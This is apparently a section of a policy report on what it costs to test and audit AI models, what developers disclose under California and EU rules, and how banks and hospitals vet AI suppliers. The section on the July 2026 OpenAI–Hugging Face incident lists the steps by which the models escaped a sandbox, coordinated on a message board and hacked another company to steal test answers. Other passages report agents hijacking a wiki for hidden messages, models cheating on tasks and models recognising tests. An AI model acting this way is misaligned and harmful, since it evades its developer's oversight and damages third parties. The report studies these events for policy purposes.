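In its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the European Commission estimated that its proposed amendment to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year, but it did not estimate the costs. More than half of the savings, about €223 million, would come from dropping companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI. The Commission assumed that this duty cost about 223,000 companies €1,000 each. Most of these companies use AI without developing it, so the largest saving would go mainly to deployers and has little to do with assessing models.

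The second-largest saving, €68 million to €204 million, came from delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready. The Commission had asked companies how much more they would spend without standards, and calculated an average increase of 34%. The answers average 34% only if the 40% of companies that named no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without those companies, the average is about 57%. The Commission then applied the 34% to the 2021 totals, so the new estimate has the same weaknesses as the old one.

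The calculation also counts delay only as a saving. It omits the cost of any extra testing an employer does because the maker of its hiring tool does not yet have to supply accuracy figures. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh them.

In the US, fiscal analysts usually ask what a law will cost the state. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing some developers of the most advanced models. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover. It could not tell whether companies would respond by changing their research or investment decisions, which would affect tax revenue.

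Such estimates are also difficult because bills change. The August 2025 version of California's SB 53, described in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), required large developers to undergo audits. The final law does not, so an estimate for the August version would have included a major expense that developers never had to pay.

| Estimate | Main figure | Whose money it counts |
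|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, 2021 | €29,277 a year per high-risk system | Companies that comply, with costs later shared along the chain |
| European Commission, 2021 | €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025 | Mainly companies that supply high-risk systems |
| European Commission, 2025 | €297 million to €433 million saved a year | Developers, deployers and public authorities |
| Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026 | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state, which would recover most of it from companies |

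None of the four counts what deployers spend on finding out about a model for themselves.

### The price of a run and the price of a test

Running a test can be cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168.

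Building the test network cost far more than running the model on it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months on the network and that GPT-6.2 Astra then made 12 attempts, the fastest of which cost about $50. At the median price per attempt, all 12 would cost about $2,000. Assuming one specialist costs $15,000 a month, five months of work costs $75,000, about 37 times as much as the 12 attempts. More than one expert worked on the network, so the real ratio is probably higher.

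A test can also become obsolete quickly. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute built harder simulations and expected one of them, Zero Energy, to last for some time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it when the institute first tested them. Measuring the next generation of models will take a harder test and more months of expert work.

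Somebody also has to interpret the result. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A bank that knew only the success rate might conclude that any OpenAI customer could break into its systems. An expert would have to explain how far the result applies to the public version of the model and to a network with a security team, and the $168 doesn't include that expert's time.

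Testing dangerous abilities also requires a secure environment. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute described security changes it had made to its testing environment and the work that remained. It has published a report on an AI agent that did something unsanctioned during a routine cyber test. This kind of security work costs roughly the same whether the institute runs a test once or a hundred times. The runs may get cheaper, since the institute has released a free tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

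### Expert testers, certificates and local trials

Tests that depend on people are more expensive to repeat. In red-teaming, experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Renda and colleagues budgeted for 30 hours of it at €200 an hour, which comes to €6,000, though they entered €5,000 in their total. That amount might buy a useful check of a small company's product, but a developer that wants specialists in biology, cyberattacks and manipulation to examine a general-purpose model would need many times more hours.

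An outside certificate for one high-risk system was expected to cost €16,800 to €23,000. The certification bodies consulted had trouble estimating a price because nobody had yet defined the requirements or test procedures. They rarely examined individual software products because they lacked the expertise, couldn't test software exhaustively, and feared legal trouble if they missed a harmful defect. With few qualified assessors and many companies needing certificates at once, prices would probably be highest in the first years of the rules.

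Lawyers could cost more than testers. Renda and colleagues found that expert legal advice costs €250 to €1,600 an hour, but left it out of their totals because companies' needs vary so much. At those rates, thirty hours would cost between €7,500 and €48,000.

In a deployer's local validation, human review also costs far more than running software. The automatic check for omissions that Lin, Welch and colleagues developed would cost between $9 and $38 for the 292 summaries in the Groningen study. If a clinician needs 20 minutes to review each summary and costs €100 an hour, which are again assumed figures, the review takes 97 hours and costs about €9,700. The software could reduce this by picking out the summaries most likely to have omissions, though few small hospitals could build it themselves.

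### When the developer hires the auditor

The developer usually pays if it hires an outside auditor, as Illinois will require of large developers and as the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to do by the end of December 2026. This seems fair, because the developer profits from the model and can spread the cost over its customers. It also creates a conflict of interest. An auditor may lose the next contract if it reports a serious fault, and may keep the client for years before anyone notices a fault it overlooked. The developer can also influence the result without pressuring the auditor, for example by asking for a narrow audit that leaves out the most doubtful claims.

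The small number of leading developers makes the conflict worse. If an auditor worked only for the six companies in the accord and each paid the same, losing one client would cost it a sixth of its income. Auditors with many clients in other industries would depend less on each developer, but may know less about AI.

One remedy is for the state to set standards for auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes a California bill under which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and audits required by state law would have to meet minimum standards. Such rules could keep out unqualified auditors and give the state a list of auditors to watch. They would do less about the conflict of interest if developers could still choose any enrolled auditor and replace one they disliked.

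A stronger remedy is to let companies pay for an assessment without choosing who does it. Renda and colleagues describe the European Medicines Agency as a possible model for an AI regulator. Drug companies pay the agency a fee to evaluate a medicine and can't take their application to a more lenient competitor. The agency organises the scientific work with national authorities, which it pays for their time. Fees and charges supplied about 86% of its €358 million budget in 2020.

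Such a body still depends on the industry as a whole for its income, which can fall sharply. The European Chemicals Agency's registration fees dropped from €78 million in 2018 to €31 million in the later accounts that Renda and colleagues cite. An AI regulator with the same problem might have to lay off testers just before several new models came out. A reserve fund or a yearly charge on developers would make its income steadier.

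Legal liability gives auditors another reason to be careful, since they might have to compensate injured patients if they approve a bad product. But the certification bodies' reluctance to examine software suggests that fear of liability can also deter assessors from taking on work. A law could limit liability to audits that fell below a clear professional standard, though regulators would first have to write that standard.

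Customers could also hire the auditor themselves. If the 500 deployers in the example split the cost of a $200,000 audit equally, each would pay $400. The auditor would then work for the organisations that rely on its findings. But each deployer would prefer the others to pay, and the developer could refuse to let the auditor in.

### When taxpayers or donors pay

A public institute does not need the developer's money. The UK's AI Security Institute is among the best known. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the government set up the institute in 2023 and that it has studied more than 30 advanced systems. According to the UK government, the institute has a larger testing team than any other government-backed AI body and helps companies find and fix weaknesses before many people use their models. British taxpayers therefore pay for work that benefits American developers and hospitals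 around the world. This may also be worthwhile for the UK, since a fault that a developer fixes before release can't harm people in Britain.

Public funding also brings pressure, because the government that pays for the institute wants AI to improve the economy and public services and might not welcome a finding that deterred investors. There is some evidence that the institute publishes unwelcome results anyway. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

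For most deployers, the larger limitation is that the institute concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and misuse of chemistry and biology. A government has good reason to pay for those tests, but a hospital could not learn from them how often a model leaves a drug allergy out of a summary. A health ministry could fund tests of that kind, and every hospital in the country could use the results.

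Non-profits such as METR, an American organisation that tests advanced models, can draw on donations. Donations free them from having to please a paying developer, but donors may lose interest or care much more about some risks than others. Non-profits also depend on developers for access. The UK institute could test models with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do, and a developer that disliked a non-profit's last report could refuse to give it the same access again. A legal right of access would therefore do more to make donor-funded testers independent than a larger donation would.

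### A leading developer and a small clinic

The leading developers earn far more than $500 million a year, the revenue above which the American state laws treat a developer as large. As a comparison for small deployers, Renda and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate that data protection rules would cost an average small or medium-sized company in the EU €3,000 to €7,200 a year, or 16% to 40% of its IT budget, which implies a budget of about €18,000. The table treats a euro as equal to a dollar, which makes little difference to the comparison.

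| Work | Cost | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of an €18,000 IT budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 runs of the Zero Energy test | $2,000 | 0.0004% | 11% |
| 30 hours of red-teaming | €6,000 | 0.001% | 33% |
| Clinicians' review of 292 summaries | €9,700 | 0.002% | 54% |
| Outside certificate for one system, upper estimate | €23,000 | 0.005% | 128% |
| One specialist for five months | $75,000 | 0.015% | 417% |

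Even a developer at the bottom of the "large" group could pay for all five with little effect on its finances. A full programme of tests for an advanced model would cost far more, and so would a regulator. If California's proposed commission cost $30 million a year and six developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $5 million, or 1% of $500 million. That is not negligible, but it is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. A shortage of qualified testers may limit such developers more than the price does.

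A clinic with an IT budget of €18,000 could not pay for a specialist or a certificate, and the clinicians' €9,700 review would take more than half the budget. Budgets have probably grown since 2013, but they would have to grow several times over to change this. Representatives of small companies told Renda and colleagues that shared systems for testing and legal advice would help. If 20 clinics using the same notes tool split the cost of the review, each would pay €485, less than 3% of its IT budget. Each clinic would still have to check whether the tool handled its own forms and abbreviations correctly.

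## What developers disclose, with and without a mandate

A clinic that cannot afford a specialist depends on what the developer publishes. Three indexes that score companies' disclosures or safety practices show large gaps at most companies. Because of mandates in California and the EU, developers now produce more documents and send reports to regulators. But when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the public learned about it mainly from voluntary statements.

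### Three indexes

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Betty Xiong, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, covers 13 companies and one leading model from each, such as OpenAI's o3. The researchers gave each company one point for every indicator it met, out of 100. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and IBM scored highest. According to Stanford University (2025), the best companies scored around 75, a middle group around 35 and the weakest around 15.

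Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used in training and about how people use their models after release. Information about use would be especially valuable to a hospital, because many failures appear only in real work. The total score is less helpful, because a company gets the same credit for stating its computing power as for describing a safety test, and it can score well while reporting poor results.

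The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates the decline. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI also joined the sample, and fewer companies cooperated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six for which the researchers had to write one. But Meta submitted a report, and its score still fell from 60 to 31.

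Many products are now agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 prominent ones in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), mostly from public information. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. The previous edition found outside safety evaluations for fewer than a tenth of 67 agents. The share in the 2025 edition is higher, at 7 in 30, but that edition covers a smaller and more prominent group.

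The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices as well as their openness. For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, outside experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators, and the best grade was a C+. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a later edition, covering nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. A bank could use these grades to compare how seriously developers take large-scale dangers, but the grades don't measure how often a model misreads a loan application.

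### The first year of California's law

Most of SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the latest transparency index can serve only as a baseline for measuring the law's effect. OpenAI and Anthropic published safety frameworks in 2023, long before California required them. In 2026 the state gained the power to penalise a large developer for not following its own framework. However, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for what a framework contains.

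In an early dispute over a framework's wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", and the group argued that its framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that it had complied, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Under the law, failing to follow the framework could be a violation rather than only a broken promise, but the state would have to enforce text that the company wrote.

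Nobody outside the government can tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. Developers submit incident reports confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, along with periodic summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

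Ziosi describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and thinks California still needs to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. By that standard, the first year was disappointing. Outsiders can hold companies to their published frameworks, but the incident reports have given deployers nothing to read.

### The EU code in practice

The EU's code of practice gives the public even less information, because signatories send their full safety reports only to the AI Office. Outsiders have to judge the system mainly by how the office responds.

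In October 2026 the EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, states that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed since. Under a purely voluntary system, the companies could have declined to answer. However, their answers go to the Commission, not to deployers.

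The Commission also relies heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

### Comparing companies inside and outside the rules

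The available comparisons don't clearly show that companies covered by disclosure mandates disclose more than those outside them. Meta refused to sign the EU code, while Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Mistral, a French developer, among the signatories. Both companies' transparency scores fell in 2025. The European Commission could not yet fine anyone at that point, so the scores are weak evidence about what an enforced mandate would do.

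IBM got the highest score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), although its Granite 3.3 model is far too small for California's law to cover. Selling to businesses may help to explain this. On the indicators about what goes into a model, such as training data, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine. Business customers may ask for this information before they buy, which would support the argument that markets can produce some disclosure without a law. But companies with a large consumer business also attract more lawsuits and press attention, and may disclose less for that reason.

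Documentation varies among developers that publish their models' weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues found that the safety sections of many popular model cards on Hugging Face contained only general warnings. Many of those models come from small teams with few staff to write documentation, and the EU exempts some open models from its documentation duties. If their model cards are less thorough than OpenAI's, the reason could therefore be the law, the developer's size or its customers. IBM also publishes the weights of its Granite models, and documents them well.

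A better study would follow similar developers just above and just below a legal threshold, before and after the law took effect. But California's threshold is so high that only a handful of companies are above it, and they differ from the rest in nearly every other way, so even a clear difference between the two groups would not show that the law had caused it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

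The incident of July 2026 allows a different kind of comparison, because several sets of rules applied, or might have applied, to the same events. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only route to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED describes what happened next:

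1. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out of the sandbox.
2. They moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.
3. They worked out that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.
4. They broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly by using stolen credentials.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal data and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. A tool company that downloads models from the site would have most needed to know about tampering, and that information came from Hugging Face, the victim. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later.

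Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that OpenAI's first account did not explain how the models worked together or how the company's internal controls might have failed. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. It showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

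OpenAI also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, review the incident. According to Mission Local, they reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents were using among themselves, and that 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the review to 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated, both of which a customer would particularly want to know when deciding whether to trust its controls.

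California's law did not require a report of the incident. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that most of the law's reportable incidents involve actual harm, beginning with bodily injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably met some of these conditions but doubt that it showed such a risk. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way. Even a compulsory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary.

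The EU learned more, and earlier. In a similar incident at Anthropic, Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The companies may have done this because of the AI Act, or to keep on good terms with a regulator that was about to gain the power to fine them.

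Later reporting was less consistent. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki to send one another messages. OpenAI filed an EU report on this, but the Commission would not say when it was filed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it. The law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS.

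Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal tests. Küsters states in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027.

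California's attorney general got further by using older laws, suing OpenAI in November for unfair competition and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give full details. OpenAI responded that it had published its own report and an independent one, had notified the affected organisations, and was being singled out for a problem that every major developer has found.

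| Source of information | What it revealed | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's notice | The attack and what it reached | Everyone |
| OpenAI's posts and technical report | Its models' role, how they escaped, missed warnings | Everyone |
| METR and Redwood Research's review | How the agents coordinated, within agreed limits | Everyone |
| SB 53 incident reporting | Nothing, because the state did not consider the incident reportable | Nobody |
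| Contacts with the EU | Early notice, then answers to questions | The Commission |
| California's investigation and lawsuit | An alleged total of more than 80 losses of control | The state, then the public |

Voluntary disclosure gave the public the most detail in this case, but the victim of the attack published first, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent once Hugging Face was investigating. A developer faces no such pressure when an incident stays inside its own network. When KQED reported in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping from tests. Meta later disclosed an incident too. Other developers may have had no incidents or may not have disclosed them, and a deployer cannot tell which.

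A voluntary system can also penalise the companies that disclose most, because, as Arnold and Llerena warn, they attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. This may be one reason why OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI's own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a requirement could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but also that the safeguards may be necessary. A requirement only to report incidents would cost a small developer much less than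 one to monitor every training run.

### What full disclosure would leave undone

Even if a developer published every test it ran, a hospital would still have to find out how far the results apply to its own product.

Many tests examine the model without the filters and monitoring used in a finished product. OpenAI had removed some protections before the July test, and it says in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. A hospital that read only about the escape could therefore overestimate the danger of a tool built on the same model. A hospital could also underestimate the danger if the model did very well on a published test of summarising, because the tool could still leave out whole notes, as the one in San Diego did. The hospital needs to know which safeguards its tool company has switched on, and the developer's test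 results will not include that.

Published results also go out of date. The December 2025 transparency index scored OpenAI's documents on o3. By July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. A hospital that had studied the o3 documents would have needed to start again if its software vendor switched to a newer model, and it might not have known about the switch. The hospital could ask in its contract for notice of every model change, then rerun a fixed set of its own difficult cases each time. Fifty old discharge summaries with known errors would be enough to catch a large decline in performance, but not a small one.

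Test results can be misleading because a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully in it than it would in actual use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could distinguish test conversations from real ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 would be chance, and people scored 0.92. The study doesn't establish how often models behave more carefully when tested, but it gives deployers a reason to test with ordinary records in their usual format rather than obviously artificial cases.

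Cheating can also inflate a model's score. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. The Hugging Face attack was an attempt to steal the answers to a test. If it had succeeded unnoticed, OpenAI might have recorded a high score that was a poor measure of how well the models could solve the tasks. A deployer who sees only the final score can't correct for cheating, but a developer can reduce the problem by reading the records of each test run and publishing how many runs it threw out.

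### Reports written to a release date

SB 53 and the EU code both tie their main reports to a model's release. Critics argue that this timing makes the reports worse because companies in a hurry to release will rush anything that stands in the way, and that safety researchers may spend time finishing a document when they could be investigating a strange result. A report due at release can also come too late. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, but its developer was already using it.

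METR therefore favours reports at regular intervals, such as every three months, and Arnold and Llerena find this increasingly attractive. A regular report could cover models that a company uses only internally, and staff would not be holding up a launch. Arnold and Llerena add the condition that the law should set minimum requirements for the risk assessments behind the report. If a company has to report only the assessments it chooses to make, it can avoid reporting by assessing less.

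The argument is plausible, but Arnold and Llerena do not compare hurried reports with unhurried ones, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Quarterly reports would also suit regulators better than deployers. If the company that supplies a hospital's tool adopts a model in the week of its release, the hospital might wait almost three months to read about the model's known failures. The hospital could rely on results for the previous model only if the two models were similar, and it would have no way to judge whether they were.

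A developer could combine the two kinds of report. On the day of release it would publish the facts it already has, such as the limit on input size, the tests it ran and the failures it saw. A month later it could publish the fuller analysis of risks, with a list of any errors found in the first document.

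## What deployers do when they buy or adopt a model

An organisation that buys an AI product can test it, ask the supplier for evidence, take the supplier's word, or start using it without asking anything. Surveys rarely sort buyers into these groups, but several ask about some kinds of checks, and the answers suggest that most buyers check little.

### Surveys of buyers

Fifth Quadrant, a market research firm, asked the most direct question in its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The insurer QBE asked British businesses about their suppliers' AI, according to Insurance Business' *UK firms race to adopt AI faster than they can govern it*. Ncontracts, which sells supplier-management tools to financial companies, surveyed people in that industry, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Risks Rank High In Ncontracts Survey*.

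| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Quadrant, 2024 | 413 people who decide AI strategy at Australian organisations with 20 or more staff | 18% had "assessed vendor's claims on AI model performance" |
| QBE, 2026 | British businesses | 28% had moved to audit suppliers' AI systems |
| Ncontracts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 173 US financial services professionals | 72% only partly knew which suppliers used AI |

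The Australian wording could cover anything from a month of testing to reading the supplier's sales material, so fewer than 18% may have run a test. But some of the remaining 82% may have built their own systems and had no supplier to check. The sample in Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Full Report* (2024) included only organisations that had deployed AI or were deploying it, and it excluded the smallest businesses, which probably check least.

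Fifth Quadrant also sorts organisations by the maturity of their AI practices. Only 6% of the least mature group had assessed a supplier's claims, compared with 12% and 23% in the middle groups and 58% in the most mature. Part of this gap comes from the method, because organisations reach a higher group by adopting practices like this.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) found that organisations with at least 1,000 employees scored highest. Those with more than four years' experience of AI averaged 54, and the rest averaged 42. The government's National AI Centre sponsored this edition. The scores cover responsible AI practices in general, so they are only indirect evidence of who checks suppliers.

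The choice of sample can greatly change a survey's results. QBE reported that 95% of British firms were using or exploring AI in 2025. In a survey of 3,500 businesses commissioned by the UK government that year, 16% used AI and another 5% planned to, according to Technopolis, one of the two research firms that carried it out. "Exploring" is a looser word than "planning", but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. QBE's respondents were probably keener on technology than the average British business, and may also check their suppliers more.

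The sponsors' interests are another reason for caution, because worrying results help QBE sell insurance and Ncontracts sell software. QBE also asked about audits in connection with cyber risk, and a security audit would not show whether a bank's tool misreads loan applications.

Even so, the Ncontracts result points to a basic obstacle, since a bank cannot test a model it does not know it is using. Suppliers can add AI to a product the bank already has. IAPP's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* quotes a speaker who thinks suppliers now release features faster than they can update their legal documents. A supplier may also pass data to another AI company without telling the customer.

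### Supplier questionnaires

Many companies vet AI suppliers under the policies they already use for other suppliers, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026). This often means sending a questionnaire. A standard one might ask whether the supplier encrypts data and has a plan for power cuts. The answers are useful, but they don't show how often a tool invents facts.

Some newer questionnaires cover AI specifically. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has the AI-CAIQ, which GLACIS (2026), an AI security company, describes as the usual baseline for evaluating AI suppliers. The related STAR for AI scheme began in October 2025 and has two levels. Suppliers assess themselves at the first level, so customers still rely on what the supplier tells them. An outside auditor assesses suppliers at the second level.

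A shared form can at least reduce repeated work. If a supplier spends eight hours on each of 500 customers' own questionnaires, the total is 4,000 hours, while a single shared form might take a day. But a shared form cannot cover every customer's work. A hospital would still need to add its own questions, such as how many of the last 1,000 summaries left out a drug allergy, who counted them, and which version of the model produced them.

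The hospital also has to understand the answers. Before the EU passed the AI Act, Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued in *The AI Act Needs a Shared Responsibility Model, and Here's Why* that most developers did not publish what deployers needed for a risk assessment. Henein added that 90% of organisations would lack the expertise to use the information anyway, though that figure is an informed guess, not a survey result. Henein proposed that developers make standard statements about their models, which deployers would use to assess and monitor their own risks.

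### What a contract promises

Answers to a questionnaire are most useful if the contract makes the supplier legally responsible for their accuracy. Three kinds of contract term matter most. A warranty is a promise about the product, and the buyer can claim compensation if it is false. An indemnity is a promise to cover the buyer's losses from a particular kind of claim, such as a copyright lawsuit. A liability cap limits the total the supplier has to pay.

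Anthropic's standard commercial terms, as they stood in mid-2025, give an idea of what a leading developer offers:

| Subject | What the customer got |
|---|---|
| Copyright | Anthropic would defend a paying customer against claims that the service or its output infringed someone's rights |
| Customer data | Anthropic would not train its models on the customer's content |
| Accuracy | No promise; the customer had to decide whether the output suited its purpose and whether a person should review it |
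| Compensation | Generally no more than the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months |
| Testing | No reverse engineering, and no deliberate bypassing of safeguards to produce harmful output without permission |

A tool company could have tested the model on doctors' notes as much as it liked, but it would have needed permission to red-team the model for dangerous advice.

Because the developer's contract caps liability and does not promise accuracy, the customer bears most of the risk of a wrong answer. Suppose the tool company pays the developer $100,000 a year, and an error in a summary leads to claims of $2 million. The copyright indemnity does not cover these claims, and even if the tool company proved that the developer had broken the contract, it could normally recover only $100,000. The hospital has no contract with the developer, and its contract with the tool company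 may contain another cap.

Insurance may not cover all of a deployer's risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that found large gaps in what standard insurance policies cover. The same report found that US lawsuits involving generative AI, which produces text or images, rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though the number started low because few companies used such tools in 2021.

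A large hospital group could negotiate better terms, for example a warranty that no more than 2% of summaries will omit an allergy. The hospital group would then have to count omissions to show that the supplier had broken the warranty. Companies rarely publish their contracts, so it is hard to tell how often buyers get such terms.

### Banks and the models they buy

American regulators have long told banks to check the models they buy. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on models such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay. The OCC (2011) version tells banks to require suppliers to explain a model's design, intended use and limitations, and to provide test results. It also tells banks to "validate their own use of vendor products", which means checking that a model works for their own customers.

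A bank often cannot see a supplier's code, so the guidance suggests other methods:

- Change the inputs and see how the results respond. If a higher income makes a loan look riskier, something may be wrong.
- Compare the model's results with those of another model.
- Find out what data the supplier used and whether they resemble the bank's own customers.
- Compare the model's predictions with what later happened to the bank's loans.

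The guidance also advised banks to plan for losing the supplier.

This arrangement put no duty on suppliers, but those that refused to provide test results risked losing business from banks. A large bank could make that threat credible, while a small one had less influence.

Suppliers did not always cooperate fully. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models* lists common problems, including poor documentation, missing development data, and no access to the model's code or developers. RiskSpan sells validation services and does not count how often each problem occurs. Some suppliers also believed the guidance did not apply to them. Proofpoint's *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products* tells banks that the company makes cybersecurity products, not financial models.

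On 17 April 2026, the supervisors replaced the guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends validating bought models but is less demanding of banks, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. On 4 November, the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks.

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance | November 2026 framework |
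|---|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | Banks | Banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets | The OCC's examiners |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned, as it came later | Excluded | The main subject |
| Bought models | Require evidence and test results from the supplier; validate the bank's own use | Understand, validate and monitor the model, even if the supplier withholds code or data | Supplier risk and testing are among 16 topics to consider |
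| Force | Guidance, worded as what banks "should" do | Not enforceable; ignoring it brings no criticism in itself | Sets no expectations for banks |

The 2026 guidance therefore goes into more detail about a simple credit-scoring model than about a chatbot that advises borrowers. The exclusion differs somewhat from the industry's request in October 2025, when the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked supervisors to clarify how the existing guidance applied to AI. The association thought the guidance's principles should apply.

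Banks that buy generative AI still have some duties. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general risk management expectations still apply and that supervisors can act against unsafe practices. The agencies also said in the bulletin announcing the change, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), that they planned to ask for information about how banks use generative AI.

Bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine inspections by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions that their examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

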